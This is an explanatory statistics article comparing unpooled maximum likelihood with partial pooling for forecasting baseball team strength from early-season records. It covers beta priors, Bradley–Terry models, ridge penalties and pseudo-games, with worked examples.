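# Partial pooling versus unpooled maximum likelihood for forecasting from small samples early in a season

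## The problem of forecasting from a few games

A baseball team has won 9 of its first 11 games in a 162-game season, and a forecaster wants to know how many of the remaining 151 it will win. Statisticians have two standard methods for this. Unpooled maximum likelihood estimates the team's quality from its own 11 results only. Partial pooling starts from the same results but moves the estimate toward the league average, and moves it further the fewer games the team has played. The same choice arises outside sport when someone has to estimate many similar quantities from small samples. A tutorial for the statistical software Stan, for example, includes surgical deaths by hospital and tumours in groups of laboratory rats. Sport is convenient for studying the problem because the rest of the season soon shows which forecast was closer.

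If the 9–2 team keeps winning at its present rate, it will win about 123.5 of its remaining 151 games. An average team would win 75.5. Real teams with this start have had very different seasons. The Los Angeles Dodgers were 9–2 on 7 April 2026 (CFJC Today, *Yamamoto in form as Dodgers top Blue Jays 4-1*, 2026) and ended the season with their 100th win (TSN, *Pages’ three-run HR in 10th helps lift Dodgers to win over Giants*, 2026), so they won 91 of their last 151 games. The Pittsburgh Pirates were also 9–2 in April 2024 (Sports Illustrated, *Pittsburgh Pirates Do Something They Haven't Done in Last 32 Years*, 2024) but finished 76–86 (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pirates 2024 season report card*, 2024), winning only 67 of their last 151. A method that uses only the first 11 results has to give both teams the same forecast.

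### Records and strengths

A team's record is a count of its results, while its strength is the unobserved ability that sets its chance of success. For now, we define strength as the chance of beating an average opponent, so a team of strength .600 would win six in ten such games over the long run.

A team's record over 11 games can differ a good deal from its underlying strength. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win*, imagine a team with a 0.75 chance of beating a certain opponent. Over an infinite series it would win three times as often as it lost, but the two teams will typically meet only once at any given point in the season, and a single result is weak evidence of that probability. Luck alone can also produce a very good record. If all 30 teams in a league had an even chance in every game, about one on average would start 9–2 or better.

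The team's chance of winning each of its remaining 151 games depends on its strength. The nine wins it already has matter to the forecast of those games only as evidence of that strength. They do count as evidence, because Jazayerli found in *Doctoring the Numbers* that teams with hot starts in the seasons from 1930 to 1999 also played better than .500 afterwards, on average. The forecaster has to decide how much to conclude from the nine wins.

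Individual players pose the same problem. A batting average is a player's hits divided by official attempts, or at-bats. In *In-season prediction of batting averages*, Brown (2008) treats it as a noisy measurement of the player's true chance of a hit, and estimates that chance from the early months of the 2005 season to predict averages in the later months.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

If the 9–2 team has the same chance *p* of winning each game and the games are independent, the probability of exactly 9 wins in 11 games is 55*p*⁹(1 − *p*)², where 55 is the number of possible orders of nine wins and two losses. This probability is 0.027 if *p* is .500, 0.089 if *p* is .600, and 0.200 if *p* is .700. When the record is fixed and *p* varies, the formula is called the likelihood, and it measures how well each value of *p* accounts for the record.

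The maximum-likelihood estimate is the strength that makes the observed results most probable. Here it is 9/11, or .818, where the likelihood is 0.299, compared with 0.213 at .900. The likelihood is the probability of the record given a particular strength. It does not depend on how common teams of that strength are, so .818 is not necessarily the most plausible strength for the team.

That information comes from the prior, a distribution describing which strengths are plausible before the team has played. In a simplified league, a quarter of the teams have strength .400, half have .500 and a quarter have .600. (Real leagues have a continuous range, but three values keep the arithmetic short.) The posterior is this distribution updated with the team's results. The forecaster multiplies each share by the likelihood of a 9–2 start at that strength, then rescales the products to add up to one.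 The chance that the team is a .600 team rises from 25 to 60 percent. The chance that it is average falls from 50 to 36 percent, leaving a 4 percent chance that it is a .400 team that got lucky.

Those shares were invented, and a forecaster with a real league has to estimate them, usually with a hierarchical model. The model has two levels. Each team's strength comes from a distribution that the whole league shares, called the league-wide prior, and each team's results then come from its strength. The forecaster fits both levels together, using every team's games. *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, does this for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements, with 919 measurements from 85 Minnesota counties. Some counties have a single measurement and one has 116. The other counties show how much radon levels vary, which helps to interpret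 the readings from a county with only one or two.

In the same way, the records of the other 29 teams help us judge the 9–2 team. If the league's records after 11 games vary about as much as they would if every game were a coin flip, a 9–2 start is probably mostly luck. If they vary much more than that, teams differ a lot in ability, and the start is better evidence that the team is good.

### Three kinds of pooling

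How much do the other teams' results reveal about this one? No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling are three answers to that question.

With no pooling, the forecaster fits every team's strength separately, with no shared prior or penalty linking them, so one team's results don't inform another's estimate. The 9–2 team gets .818 and a forecast of 123.5 further wins. *Chapter 15 Hierarchical Models are Exciting*, in the textbook Bayes Rules!, illustrates the problem with 36 runners in their fifties and sixties who repeatedly entered a ten-mile race. One of them had run five times and had been getting faster. A line fitted to those five times alone predicts that the runner will be faster still at 62, although the other 35 runners' results show that people of this age mostly slow down. No pooling also gives the forecaster no basis for predicting the results of a runner or team that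 has not yet competed.

Complete pooling, the opposite extreme, gives every team the league average. The 9–2 team and a team that has started 2–9 both get an estimate of .500 and a forecast of 75.5 more wins. The estimate hardly changes from week to week because it uses the whole league's games, but it rules out in advance the differences between teams that the forecaster wants to know about.

Partial pooling estimates each team's winning percentage as a weighted average of its own record and the league average, with more weight on the record as the team plays more games. In the simplest version, the league-wide prior counts as *K* imaginary games with average results, called prior games, and the team's own record has weight *n*/(*n* + *K*) after *n* real games. For the 9–2 team, the estimate falls between the league average of .500 and the team's own .818.

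Complete pooling and no pooling are limiting cases of the hierarchical model. Let τ be the between-team spread, the standard deviation of true strengths across the league. If τ is zero, all teams are equally good, any difference between their records is luck, and the model reduces to complete pooling. As τ grows without limit, the prior becomes so wide that it no longer pulls even extreme records toward the league average, and the model reduces to no pooling. Both Stan's tutorial and the University of Toronto notes describe the three methods on this scale. A forecaster who picks no pooling still assumes something about the league, namely that its teams differ without limit, which is implausible for professional baseball.

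### The Bradley–Terry model

No team plays an average opponent every day, and nine wins against weak teams are worth less than nine against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model takes opponents into account. It gives each team *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

If an average team has π = 1, then π is simply a team's odds of beating an average team. A team that would win 60 percent of such games has π = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. It is often easier to work with the log-strength λ = log π, because the log-odds that one team beats another are then the difference of their log-strengths:

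$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j.$$

Phelan and Whelan (2017), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball*, fitted a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model to the 2017 season. They estimated a log-strength of 0.38 for the Dodgers and −0.28 for the San Francisco Giants. The difference of 0.66 gives the Dodgers odds of e^0.66, or about 1.93 to 1, of beating the Giants, which is a 66 percent chance. Their chance of beating an average team, with log-strength 0, is 59 percent. If the 9–2 team had met only average opponents, its record alone would imply odds of 9 to 2 and a log-strength of 1.50.

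The formula uses only the differences between teams' log-strengths, so adding the same amount to every team's log-strength changes no probability. Fitting the model therefore requires fixing the scale, commonly by making the log-strengths sum to zero, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect the many arguments that lead to it in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. One of the simplest starts from the rule that odds multiply along a chain. If team A is a 2 to 1 favorite over B, and B is a 3 to 1 favorite over C, then A should be a 6 to 1 favorite over C. Applying this rule to every set of three teams gives the Bradley–Terry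 formula.

The rule also limits which sets of probabilities the model can represent. A league of 30 teams has 435 pairings, each of which could in principle have its own probability, but the model describes them all with 29 free parameters. Having so few parameters helps greatly when data are scarce. However, as Fang and colleagues point out, the model cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. The basic version also leaves out home advantage, though modellers can add a term for it.

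### Measuring forecast error

Researchers compare methods by fitting each one to the games before some date, forecasting the games after it, and scoring the forecasts against the results. Phelan and Whelan use mean absolute error, which is the absolute difference between a team's predicted and actual wins in the remaining games, averaged over the 30 teams. It is measured in wins, so it is easy to read. Brown uses squared error, which squares each difference before adding them up and so gives large misses more weight.

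Mean absolute error and mean squared error can rank forecasts differently. The 2026 Dodgers won 91 of their last 151 games, and the 2024 Pirates won 67. A forecast of 79 wins for both teams misses each by 12. A forecast of 85 misses the Dodgers by 6 and the Pirates by 18. The mean absolute error is 12 wins in both cases, but the mean squared error rises from 144 to 180, because a miss of 18 counts nine times as much as a miss of 6 when errors are squared.

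Log loss scores probabilities instead of totals. If a forecaster gave probability *q* to the result that occurred, the loss is −log *q*, where log is the natural logarithm. A forecaster who gives the 9–2 team an .818 chance of winning its next game has a loss of 0.20 if it wins and 1.70 if it is beaten. With a forecast of .600, the losses are 0.51 and 0.92. The more confident forecast has a smaller loss when it is right but a much larger one when it is wrong, and the loss is infinite if a result given zero probability occurs. The log predictive density in Stan's tutorial is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

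Even a forecaster who knew every team's strength exactly would not get any of these scores down to zero. A team with a .600 chance of winning each of 151 games will win 90.6 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. This chance variation in future results, called outcome noise, is enough to produce a mean absolute error of nearly 5 wins over 151 games, whichever method the forecaster uses.

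## What unpooled maximum likelihood does with a short record

The unpooled estimate for the 9–2 team is its winning percentage, .818. Such estimates are right on average, but one made from 11 games can be far off.

### The error in a winning percentage

Count each win as 1 and each loss as 0. If the team wins with probability *p*, a single game has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent games add up, so the number of wins in *n* games has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the wins by *n* divides their variance by *n*², which gives the variance of the estimate:

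$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the team's strength. For an average team it is .151 after 11 games, .079 after 40 and .039 after 162. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games. The team's strength has little effect on the standard error, which is .148 after 11 games for a .600 team.

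An error of .151 is about 23 wins over the remaining 151 games. The unpooled forecast of 123.5 more wins would give the team about 132 for the season. *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball* (Palmer, 2017) lists the teams since 1901 with their wins adjusted to a 162-game season, and none has more than 121. The 95 percent confidence interval for the team's strength, based on the 11 games, runs from about .48 to .98, so it includes both an average team and one that almost never loses.

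The formula can also understate the error. It requires *p*, which the forecaster doesn't know, so the forecaster usually substitutes the estimate. An estimate of .818 after 11 games gives a standard error of .116, and an unbeaten team's estimate of 1.000 gives a standard error of zero.

### Why early tables spread too widely

Records in a league table differ partly because the teams differ in strength and partly because of luck. If the luck is independent of the strengths, the two variances add:

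$$\text{variance of records} = \text{variance of strengths} + \text{variance of luck}.$$

*Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces a calculation of this kind by the baseball analysts Phil Birnbaum and Tom Tango. Full-season winning percentages in the major leagues had a standard deviation of .070. Luck over 162 games has a standard deviation of .039, so the between-team spread must be about √(.070² − .039²), or .058. If that spread stays the same all season, the sum above also gives the expected spread of an early table:

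| Games played | Luck | True strengths | Records in the table | Share of variance due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | .151 | .058 | .162 | 87% |
| 40 | .079 | .058 | .098 | 65% |
| 162 | .039 | .058 | .070 | 31% |

After 11 games, teams' records are nearly three times as spread out as their true strengths. A forecaster who guessed .500 for every team would have a typical error of .058, compared with .151 for one who used each team's record as the estimate of its strength.

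Luck alone can produce standings that look normal. SABR's *Which Great Teams Were Just Lucky?* describes a league of 16 teams in which a coin toss decides every game. Even after a full season, about five of the 16 should finish with more than 87 wins or fewer than 75, and about one should have more than 93 wins or more than 93 losses.

Season length affects comparisons between sports for the same reason. Lopez and colleagues note that the best team in a season wins roughly 87 percent of its games in the National Football League and 61 percent in Major League Baseball. In *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner measured the standard deviation of winning percentages as .210 in football, where teams played about 14 games a season, and .084 in baseball, where they played about 155. Luck alone would give .134 and .040. Football teams do differ more in strength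 than baseball teams, but the short season makes the gap between the sports look larger than it is.

The excess spread matters most at the top and bottom of the table, because an extreme record usually reflects luck as well as ability. Palmer simulated 1,000 seasons of a 30-team league, choosing each team's true strength. Teams that won 104 to 106 games were, on average, only good enough to expect 96.5 wins, while teams that won 59 to 61 were good enough to expect 67.4. Teams that won about 81 games were about as good as their records. Results for real teams since 1901 are close to the simulated ones. Teams with 104 to 106 wins averaged 94.8 the following year, and those with 59 to 61 averaged 67.5. These figures don't isolate luck as the simulation does, because teams change their players over the winter.

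After only a few games the exaggeration is much greater. A team that wins its opening game has a maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.000, but Bill James Online found that such teams won .506 of their remaining games. FanGraphs' *Elo vs. Regression to the Mean* gives the example of a team that starts 15–10, a pace of 97 wins over a full season. Far more teams start 15–10 than finish with 97 wins, so most teams with that start must slow down. Baseball Prospectus counted 35 teams between 1901 and 2011 that had won at least nine of their first ten games, which gave them estimates of .900 or 1.000. They finished with a combined winning percentage of .576, or about .553 once the first ten games are removed.

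Luck changes the order of the teams as well as the distances between them. In another of Palmer's simulations, the best of 30 teams finished first after 162 games in only 40 percent of seasons. Sire and Redner (2008), in *Understanding Baseball Team Standings and Streaks*, derived a rough condition for the standings to rank neighboring teams correctly. By that condition, 30 teams with strengths as varied as those of 1961 to 2005 would need a season much longer than about 2,800 games.

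### Infinite and undefined strengths

The Bradley–Terry model can produce worse errors than these. Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the unpooled fit chooses strengths so that each team's expected number of wins in the games it has played equals its actual number. A 6–0 team therefore needs a win probability of 1 in all six games. No finite strength gives that probability, and increasing the team's strength always raises the likelihood, so the estimate is infinite.

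Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the simplest case, in which player A beats player B five times in a row. If *p* is A's chance of winning a game, the likelihood is *p*⁵, which is largest at *p* = 1, so the fitted model gives B no chance of winning a sixth game. Yet two equal players would produce a 5–0 result, one way or the other, in one of 16 such series on average. If B wins the sixth game, the forecast's log loss is infinite. Glickman accepts that the estimate *p* = 1 correctly summarizes the likelihood, but considers it a poor prediction.

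In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. gave the exact condition for finite estimates. However one divides the teams into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every team to every other team, as when A has beaten B and B has beaten C. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, sets out the two ways in which the condition can fail:

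- If the groups have never played each other, the results give no basis for comparing a team in one with a team in the other.
- If one group has won every game between them, doubling the strength of all its teams leaves the probabilities within each group unchanged and raises the probability of every result between the groups. The forecaster can repeat the doubling forever, so the likelihood has no maximum.

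Maximum likelihood can estimate infinite differences in strength even when every team has won and lost. In an example from Butler and Whelan, teams A and B split two games, C and D split two games, and A beats C once. Because A won the only game between the two pairs, the fit makes both A and B infinitely stronger than C and D. It gives B a probability of 1 of beating D, although the two have never met and B's only win was over A.

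Early baseball standings can also fail the condition. In the first days of the 2025 season, Paine's *Will the Dodgers Ever Lose?* listed the Los Angeles Dodgers at 7–0, the San Diego Padres at 6–0 and the Atlanta Braves at 0–6. Nobody had beaten the Dodgers or the Padres, so no chain of wins led to either team, and any probability from 0 to 1 for a game between them fitted the results equally well. The Braves had played only these two teams, so the fit put Atlanta infinitely below both but left its strength relative to the other 27 teams undetermined.

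Baseball soon gets past this stage because its teams play almost every day. Phelan and Whelan call the sport practically immune to infinite and undefined estimates, whereas in college football the problem can last for most of a season. Butler and Whelan fitted the model to the 16 football teams of the Western Athletic Conference in 1998. By mid-October most teams had played three conference games, and many pairs had a fitted probability of 0 or 1, or none at all. To rank the teams, Butler and Whelan averaged each team's fitted probabilities of beating the other 15, counting an undetermined probability as one half. Brigham Young was rated .233 with a 2–1 record, having beaten two winless teams and lost to a team with no other win. It won its next five conference games and finished 7–1, with a rating of .813. At the end of the season, three teams were still rated infinitely weaker than the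 other 13, because none of the three had beaten anyone outside their own group.

A forecaster can keep the estimates finite by adding a few imaginary, evenly split games to the data, which is already a form of partial pooling.

### Opponents of uncertain strength

Even when every estimate is finite, a short schedule adds error. A game gives evidence only about the difference between two teams' log-strengths, so the estimate for one team depends on the estimates for its opponents. For two evenly matched teams that have met *n* times, the estimated difference has a variance of roughly 4/*n*, which is the variance of a winning percentage converted to the log-odds scale.

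Suppose A has played six games against B, B has played six against C, and A has never met C. The forecaster has to estimate the difference between A and C by adding the estimated differences between A and B and between B and C. The variances also add, giving 4/6 + 4/6, so the standard error is about 1.15, compared with about 0.82 if A and C had played each other six times. An error of 1.15 would make an even matchup look like one with a 76 percent favorite.

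When a team has faced many different opponents, errors in the opponents' estimates partly cancel. Early in a season it has faced only a few, often several times each, so one badly estimated opponent can distort its rating. The Braves' first six games were against just two opponents. In large leagues, too, the error of the unpooled fit depends on which teams have played each other and is larger when the schedule is weakly connected, according to the research that Fang and colleagues survey.

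A full baseball season reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since teams still play opponents in their own division more often than they play other teams. When Glickman fitted all 2,430 games of 2025, the unpooled estimates ranged from 0.386 for the Milwaukee Brewers to −0.979 for the Colorado Rockies. Glickman also tried three fits that pulled the estimates together, choosing the strength of the pull by how well each fit predicted games left out of the data. All three reduced the gap between those two teams by a third to two fifths. The unpooled gap implies that Milwaukee would beat Colorado 80 percent of the time at a neutral site, while under one of the three alternatives, the probability is 71 percent.

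### The case for maximum likelihood

Unpooled maximum likelihood requires no assumption about how strengths vary across the league, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a prior or decide which teams are similar enough to share one. Two people who use the same model and results will get the same estimates. If a team really is exceptional, its estimate isn't pulled toward the average.

Unpooled maximum likelihood is also a sensible way to summarize results when teams have played different schedules. *Bradley-Terry Modeling with Multiple Game Outcomes with Applications to College Hockey* (2021) presents it as a straightforward rating that, unlike winning percentage, accounts for the strength of each team's opponents. Butler and Whelan point out that if every team has played every other equally often, the ratings put the teams in the same order as their records. For a league that wants to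 rank teams on their results so far, this may be preferable to a method that pulls records toward the average.

Maximum likelihood estimates are accurate with enough data, but these large-sample results offer little reassurance about 11 games. Fang and colleagues review proofs that Bradley–Terry estimates converge on the true strengths as a league grows, even if each team meets only a small fraction of the others, provided the schedule connects the teams well. The errors also become approximately normal, so the forecaster can calculate confidence intervals. In large samples maximum likelihood is efficient, meaning that its variance approaches the lowest that standard theory allows for an unbiased method.

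A simple winning percentage is unbiased in samples of any size. If a team of strength .550 could replay its first 11 games many times, its winning percentages would average exactly .550. That average includes the team's bad starts as well as its good ones, but a forecaster looking at the top of the table sees mostly teams whose starts were lucky, which is why teams with hot starts tend to disappoint later. The variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is also the smallest of any unbiased estimate based on the team's own wins and losses, so the forecaster can do better with the same 11 results only by accepting some bias.

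## How partial pooling forms its estimate

Partial pooling moves a team's record toward the league average, which introduces some bias. The size of the shift depends on the variance due to luck and the variance in true differences between teams.

### The normal case

The algebra is simplest when every distribution is normal. Let *y* be a team's record, θ its strength and *m* the league average. Luck makes *y* vary around θ with variance σ², and the league-wide prior for θ has mean *m* and variance τ².

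The forecaster multiplies the prior by the likelihood to get the posterior. Leaving out constants, the product is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\times\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The exponents add up to a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also normal, with its mean at its peak. The slope is zero there, which requires

$$\frac{y-\theta}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\theta-m}{\tau^2}.$$

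Solving for θ gives the posterior mean:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-m).$$

The estimate keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of a team's deviation from the league average, which is the share of the variance in the league table that comes from true strengths. After 11 games of a baseball season, luck accounts for 87 percent of that variance, so the forecaster keeps 13 percent of the deviation. A 9–2 team is .318 above the average of .500, so the forecaster adds 13 percent of .318, or .041, to the average and estimates .541.

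The posterior variance is σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²), which is smaller than either σ² or τ². With σ = .151 and τ = .058, the posterior standard deviation is .054. Before the season it was .058 for every team, so 11 games have reduced the forecaster's uncertainty by only about 7 percent.

### Prior games

For wins and losses, the convenient prior is a beta distribution. Its density on the range from 0 to 1 is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1)(1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The likelihood of *w* wins in *n* games is proportional to *p*^*w*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−*w*). Multiplying the two adds their exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with *a* + *w* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *w* in place of *b*. If we write *K* for *a* + *b*, the posterior mean is

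$$\frac{a+w}{K+n} = \frac{n}{n+K}\cdot\frac{w}{n} + \frac{K}{n+K}\cdot\frac{a}{K}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the team's record, *w*/*n*, and the prior mean, *a*/*K*. It is also the winning percentage the team would have if it had also played *K* earlier games and won *a* of them, which is why *K* is a number of prior games.

With *K* = 80, an average team would have won 40 of the imaginary games. The estimate for the 9–2 team is (9 + 40)/(11 + 80), or .538, and the forecast is about 81 wins in the remaining 151 games. The team's own record has a weight of 12 percent. A team that started 2–9 gets .462 and about 70 more wins. Of the teams that started 9–2, the 2026 Dodgers beat the forecast of 81 by 10 wins, and the 2024 Pirates fell 14 short. The unpooled forecast of 123.5 was too high by 32 for the Dodgers and by 56 for the Pirates.

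The prior mean doesn't have to be .500. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, another chapter of Bayes Rules!, gives the example of the Bechdel test, which a film passes if at least two women in it talk to each other about something besides a man. An optimist's prior carries the weight of 15 films, 14 of which pass. If 6 of 13 sampled films pass, the optimist's estimate is 71 percent. If 46 of 99 pass, it is 53 percent, although the pass rate is about 46 percent in both samples.

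Writers count prior games in different ways. Stan's tutorial treats *a* − 1 and *b* − 1 as the prior successes and failures, so a flat prior, with *a* = *b* = 1, counts as no data. Under that convention, the prior in the baseball example counts as 78 games instead of 80, but the posterior is the same.

The normal and beta versions give almost the same weight. One game between evenly matched teams has a variance of .25, so σ² is about .25/*n* after *n* games. Substituting this into the normal weight gives

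$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + .25/n} = \frac{n}{n + .25/\tau^2},$$

so *K* is about .25/τ². Baseball's between-team spread of .058 makes *K* about 74. Football teams differ more in strength, and the figures of Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner imply a *K* of only about 10. A 9–2 football team would therefore get an estimate of about .67.

Baseball analysts use this rule and call it "regression to the mean". FanGraphs adds about 70 average games to a team's record. Paine, in *How to Predict MLB Records From Early Results*, adds 67, which turns a 6–2 start into an estimate of .527. The number added stays at 67 all season, so the team's own record has half the weight once it has played 67 games. The exact number matters little in April. Changing *K* from 80 to 67 raises the forecast for the 9–2 team by one win.

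### Units with different amounts of data

Two teams with the same winning percentage get different estimates if one has played more games. FanGraphs adds 70 games of .500 play to each team's record, which puts a 15–10 team at .526 and a 60–40 team at .559, although both have won 60 percent of their games. Brown likewise pulls the batting averages of players with few at-bats further toward the mean than those of regular players.

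Unequal amounts of data can also change the order of the estimates. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an example from medicine. Researchers had tested the blood of 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. Each city's rate is the proportional difference between its number of positive tests and the number expected from the ages of the people tested, so .293 means 29 percent more cases than expected and zero is about average. The cities had samples of different sizes, so their standard errors ranged from .039 to .304. Efron and Morris estimated the between-city spread at about .11. Some of their results were:

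| City | Observed rate | Standard error | Pull toward zero | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .293 | .304 | 88% | .035 |
| 2 | .214 | .039 | 10% | .192 |
| 32 | −.294 | .179 | 72% | −.083 |
| 33 | −.296 | .064 | 24% | −.225 |
| 36 | −.665 | .216 | 79% | −.140 |

City 1 had the highest observed rate, but its standard error was larger than the rate itself. City 2's observed rate was lower but far more precise, so its pooled estimate is higher than City 1's. Under the model, City 2 has about a 92 percent chance of having the higher true rate. Cities 32 and 33 had nearly identical observed rates, yet the pooled estimate for City 33 is almost three times as far from zero. Someone deciding where to send doctors would choose different cities using the observed rates than using the pooled estimates.

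Efron and Morris calculated that, at the most likely value of the between-city spread, the observed rates had nearly five times the expected squared error of the pooled estimates. That comparison depends on their model because, as Brown points out, there were no later data to check the estimates against.

A forecaster may also need to estimate the center toward which the estimates move, as with the cities. A baseball league's average winning percentage is always .500, because each win is another team's loss, but the average batting ability or infection rate is unknown. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fairall and Glinnan, 2026) shows that if nothing is known about the center beforehand, its best estimate is a weighted average of the units' results. Each unit's weight is proportional to the fraction of its deviation from the center that its estimate keeps. The units with the least data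 therefore have their estimates moved furthest toward the center and have the least influence on where it is.

### Why a biased estimate can be closer

Suppose again that a team of strength .550 could replay its first 11 games many times. Its winning percentages would average .550, with a standard deviation of .150. With 80 prior games, the pooled estimates would average .506, a bias of −.044. But their standard deviation would be only .018, because luck affects just the 12 percent of the estimate that comes from the record. The typical error would be .048, about a third of the error in the unpooled estimate. This is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation.

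The same argument works for a whole league. Let η be the weight on a team's own record and *v* the variance of luck. The error in the pooled estimate has two parts. One is η times the luck in the record, and the other is 1 − η times the team's true distance from the league average. If luck is independent of strength, the expected squared error, averaged over the league, is

$$R(\eta) = \eta^2 v + (1-\eta)^2\tau^2.$$

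As the forecaster relies less on the record, the variance term η²*v* shrinks and the average squared bias, (1 − η)²τ², grows. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives η*v* = (1 − η)τ², so η = τ²/(τ² + *v*). This is the same weight as in the normal case, but the derivation used only means and variances, so no other weighted average of the record and the league average has a lower expected squared error, even if the strengths don't follow a normal distribution.

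After 11 baseball games, partial pooling with the best weight has a typical error of .054. That is far below the .151 for the unpooled estimates but only slightly below the .058 for the league average, which ignores the results.

Partial pooling can help even when the weight isn't exactly right. Win Vector's *Partial Pooling*, a data-science tutorial, simulated 1,000 data sets, each with ten locations and three observations per location. The standard deviation was 10 for observations within a location and 3 for the true values across locations. Estimating a location from its own average gave a mean squared error of 31.7, and partial pooling reduced this to 15.0. The error fell even though the tutorial pooled too little, having estimated the spread between locations from their raw averages, which include noise. In one data set, it gave the locations' own averages a weight of 48 percent, when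 the correct weight based on the true variances was 21 percent.

Partial pooling doesn't reduce the expected error for every team. Fairall and Glinnan show that it does so for a unit of true strength θ exactly when

$$(\theta-m)^2 < \frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta}\,v.$$

After 11 games with *K* = 80, this holds for any team whose strength is between about .34 and .66. A team outside that range would average more than 107 wins or fewer than 55 over a full season. If a team's strength were .700, its pooled estimates would average only .524 and its own record would be the better guide, but the forecaster can't identify such a team in April.

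Whether the pooled estimate is biased also depends on what one averages over. It is biased for a team of fixed strength that replays its games. But if the prior is correct, it equals the average strength of all teams with a given record, while the record is too extreme. The second average is the relevant one for a forecaster, who knows a team's record but not its strength. FanGraphs simulated 10,000 teams with strengths distributed as in the major leagues. After 1,000 games, the average estimate and average strength were both .547 for teams with pooled estimates above .500, and both .454 for those below.

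### Ridge penalties and normal priors

A forecaster can get the same kind of estimate without mentioning a prior. Ridge regression, a standard method for stabilizing estimates, subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood before maximizing it. For the Bradley–Terry model, the quantity to maximize is

$$\ell(\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_J) - \frac{c}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i^2,$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, *J* is the number of teams and the constant *c* sets the size of the penalty. A set of log-strengths far from zero now has to fit the results much better to be worth its penalty. With *c* = 0, the method is unpooled maximum likelihood.

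If the log-strengths come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of this prior is −Σλ*ᵢ*²/(2τ²) plus a constant. Adding it to the log-likelihood gives the logarithm of the posterior, which is the ridge formula with *c* = 1/τ². The ridge estimate is therefore the posterior mode, the most probable set of strengths under this prior, as Varin and Firth (2024) explain in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*.

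The penalty also removes the infinite estimates, because a team's expected wins no longer have to equal its actual wins. In the ridge fit, the derivative for team *i* is zero when

$$\text{actual wins} - \text{expected wins} = c\lambda_i.$$

A 6–0 team can now have fewer than six expected wins, so its strength is finite. If the 9–2 team's 11 opponents were all average, a penalty of *c* = 20 gives it a log-strength of 0.154, compared with 1.50 in the unpooled fit. A log-strength of 0.154 means a .538 chance of beating an average team, the same as with 80 prior games.

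The two results match because an even game contributes 1/4 to the curvature of the log-likelihood, so a penalty of *c* has about the same effect as 4*c* even games. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) contains a similar conversion for the effect of picking first in a video game. A normal prior on that effect with a standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to *c* = 4, or about sixteen games in which the first pick made no difference.

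Partial pooling can be Bayesian or classical, although people often present it as the Bayesian method and maximum likelihood as the classical one. A classical statistician who adds a ridge penalty gets the same strengths as a Bayesian who reports the posterior mode under a normal prior. The Bayesian also has a full posterior distribution, which is useful for turning strengths into forecast probabilities. The practical difference between partial pooling and unpooled maximum likelihood is that partial pooling shrinks the estimates. Fairall and Glinnan treat the shared prior as a device that the researcher chooses, without requiring that the units really come from a common population.

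Varin and Firth likewise call the normal distribution "purely a working assumption". They tested it by drawing the strengths in some simulations from a distribution with much heavier tails, so that a few competitors were far better or worse than the rest. The accuracy of the forecasts hardly changed.

Varin and Firth also tried a penalty that Firth designed in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood on the log-odds scale. It makes the strengths finite and shrinks them a little. This penalty improved the forecasts, but less than the ridge penalty, which shrinks the strengths more. Varin and Firth were not surprised, since a method with little bias doesn't necessarily predict well.

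### Pseudo-games and the phantom player

Glickman describes two ways to shrink Bradley–Terry estimates by adding imaginary results to the data. Both need only ordinary regression software, and both express the amount of shrinkage as a number of games.

One method adds pseudo-games between every pair of teams. Each team gets δ extra wins and δ extra losses against every other team, where δ can be a fraction. If A has beaten B five times out of five and δ is 1, A's record against B becomes 6–1, and in a league of two, A's estimated chance of winning the next game falls from 1 to .857. To choose δ, Glickman suggests asking what chance *q* A should have of beating B again after a single win, if nothing else is known about them. The answer determines δ:

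$$\delta = \frac{1-q}{2q-1}.$$

A *q* of .99 gives a δ of about 0.01, while a *q* of .60 gives a δ of 2. Pseudo-games affect only the differences between teams, so the forecaster still has to set the scale.

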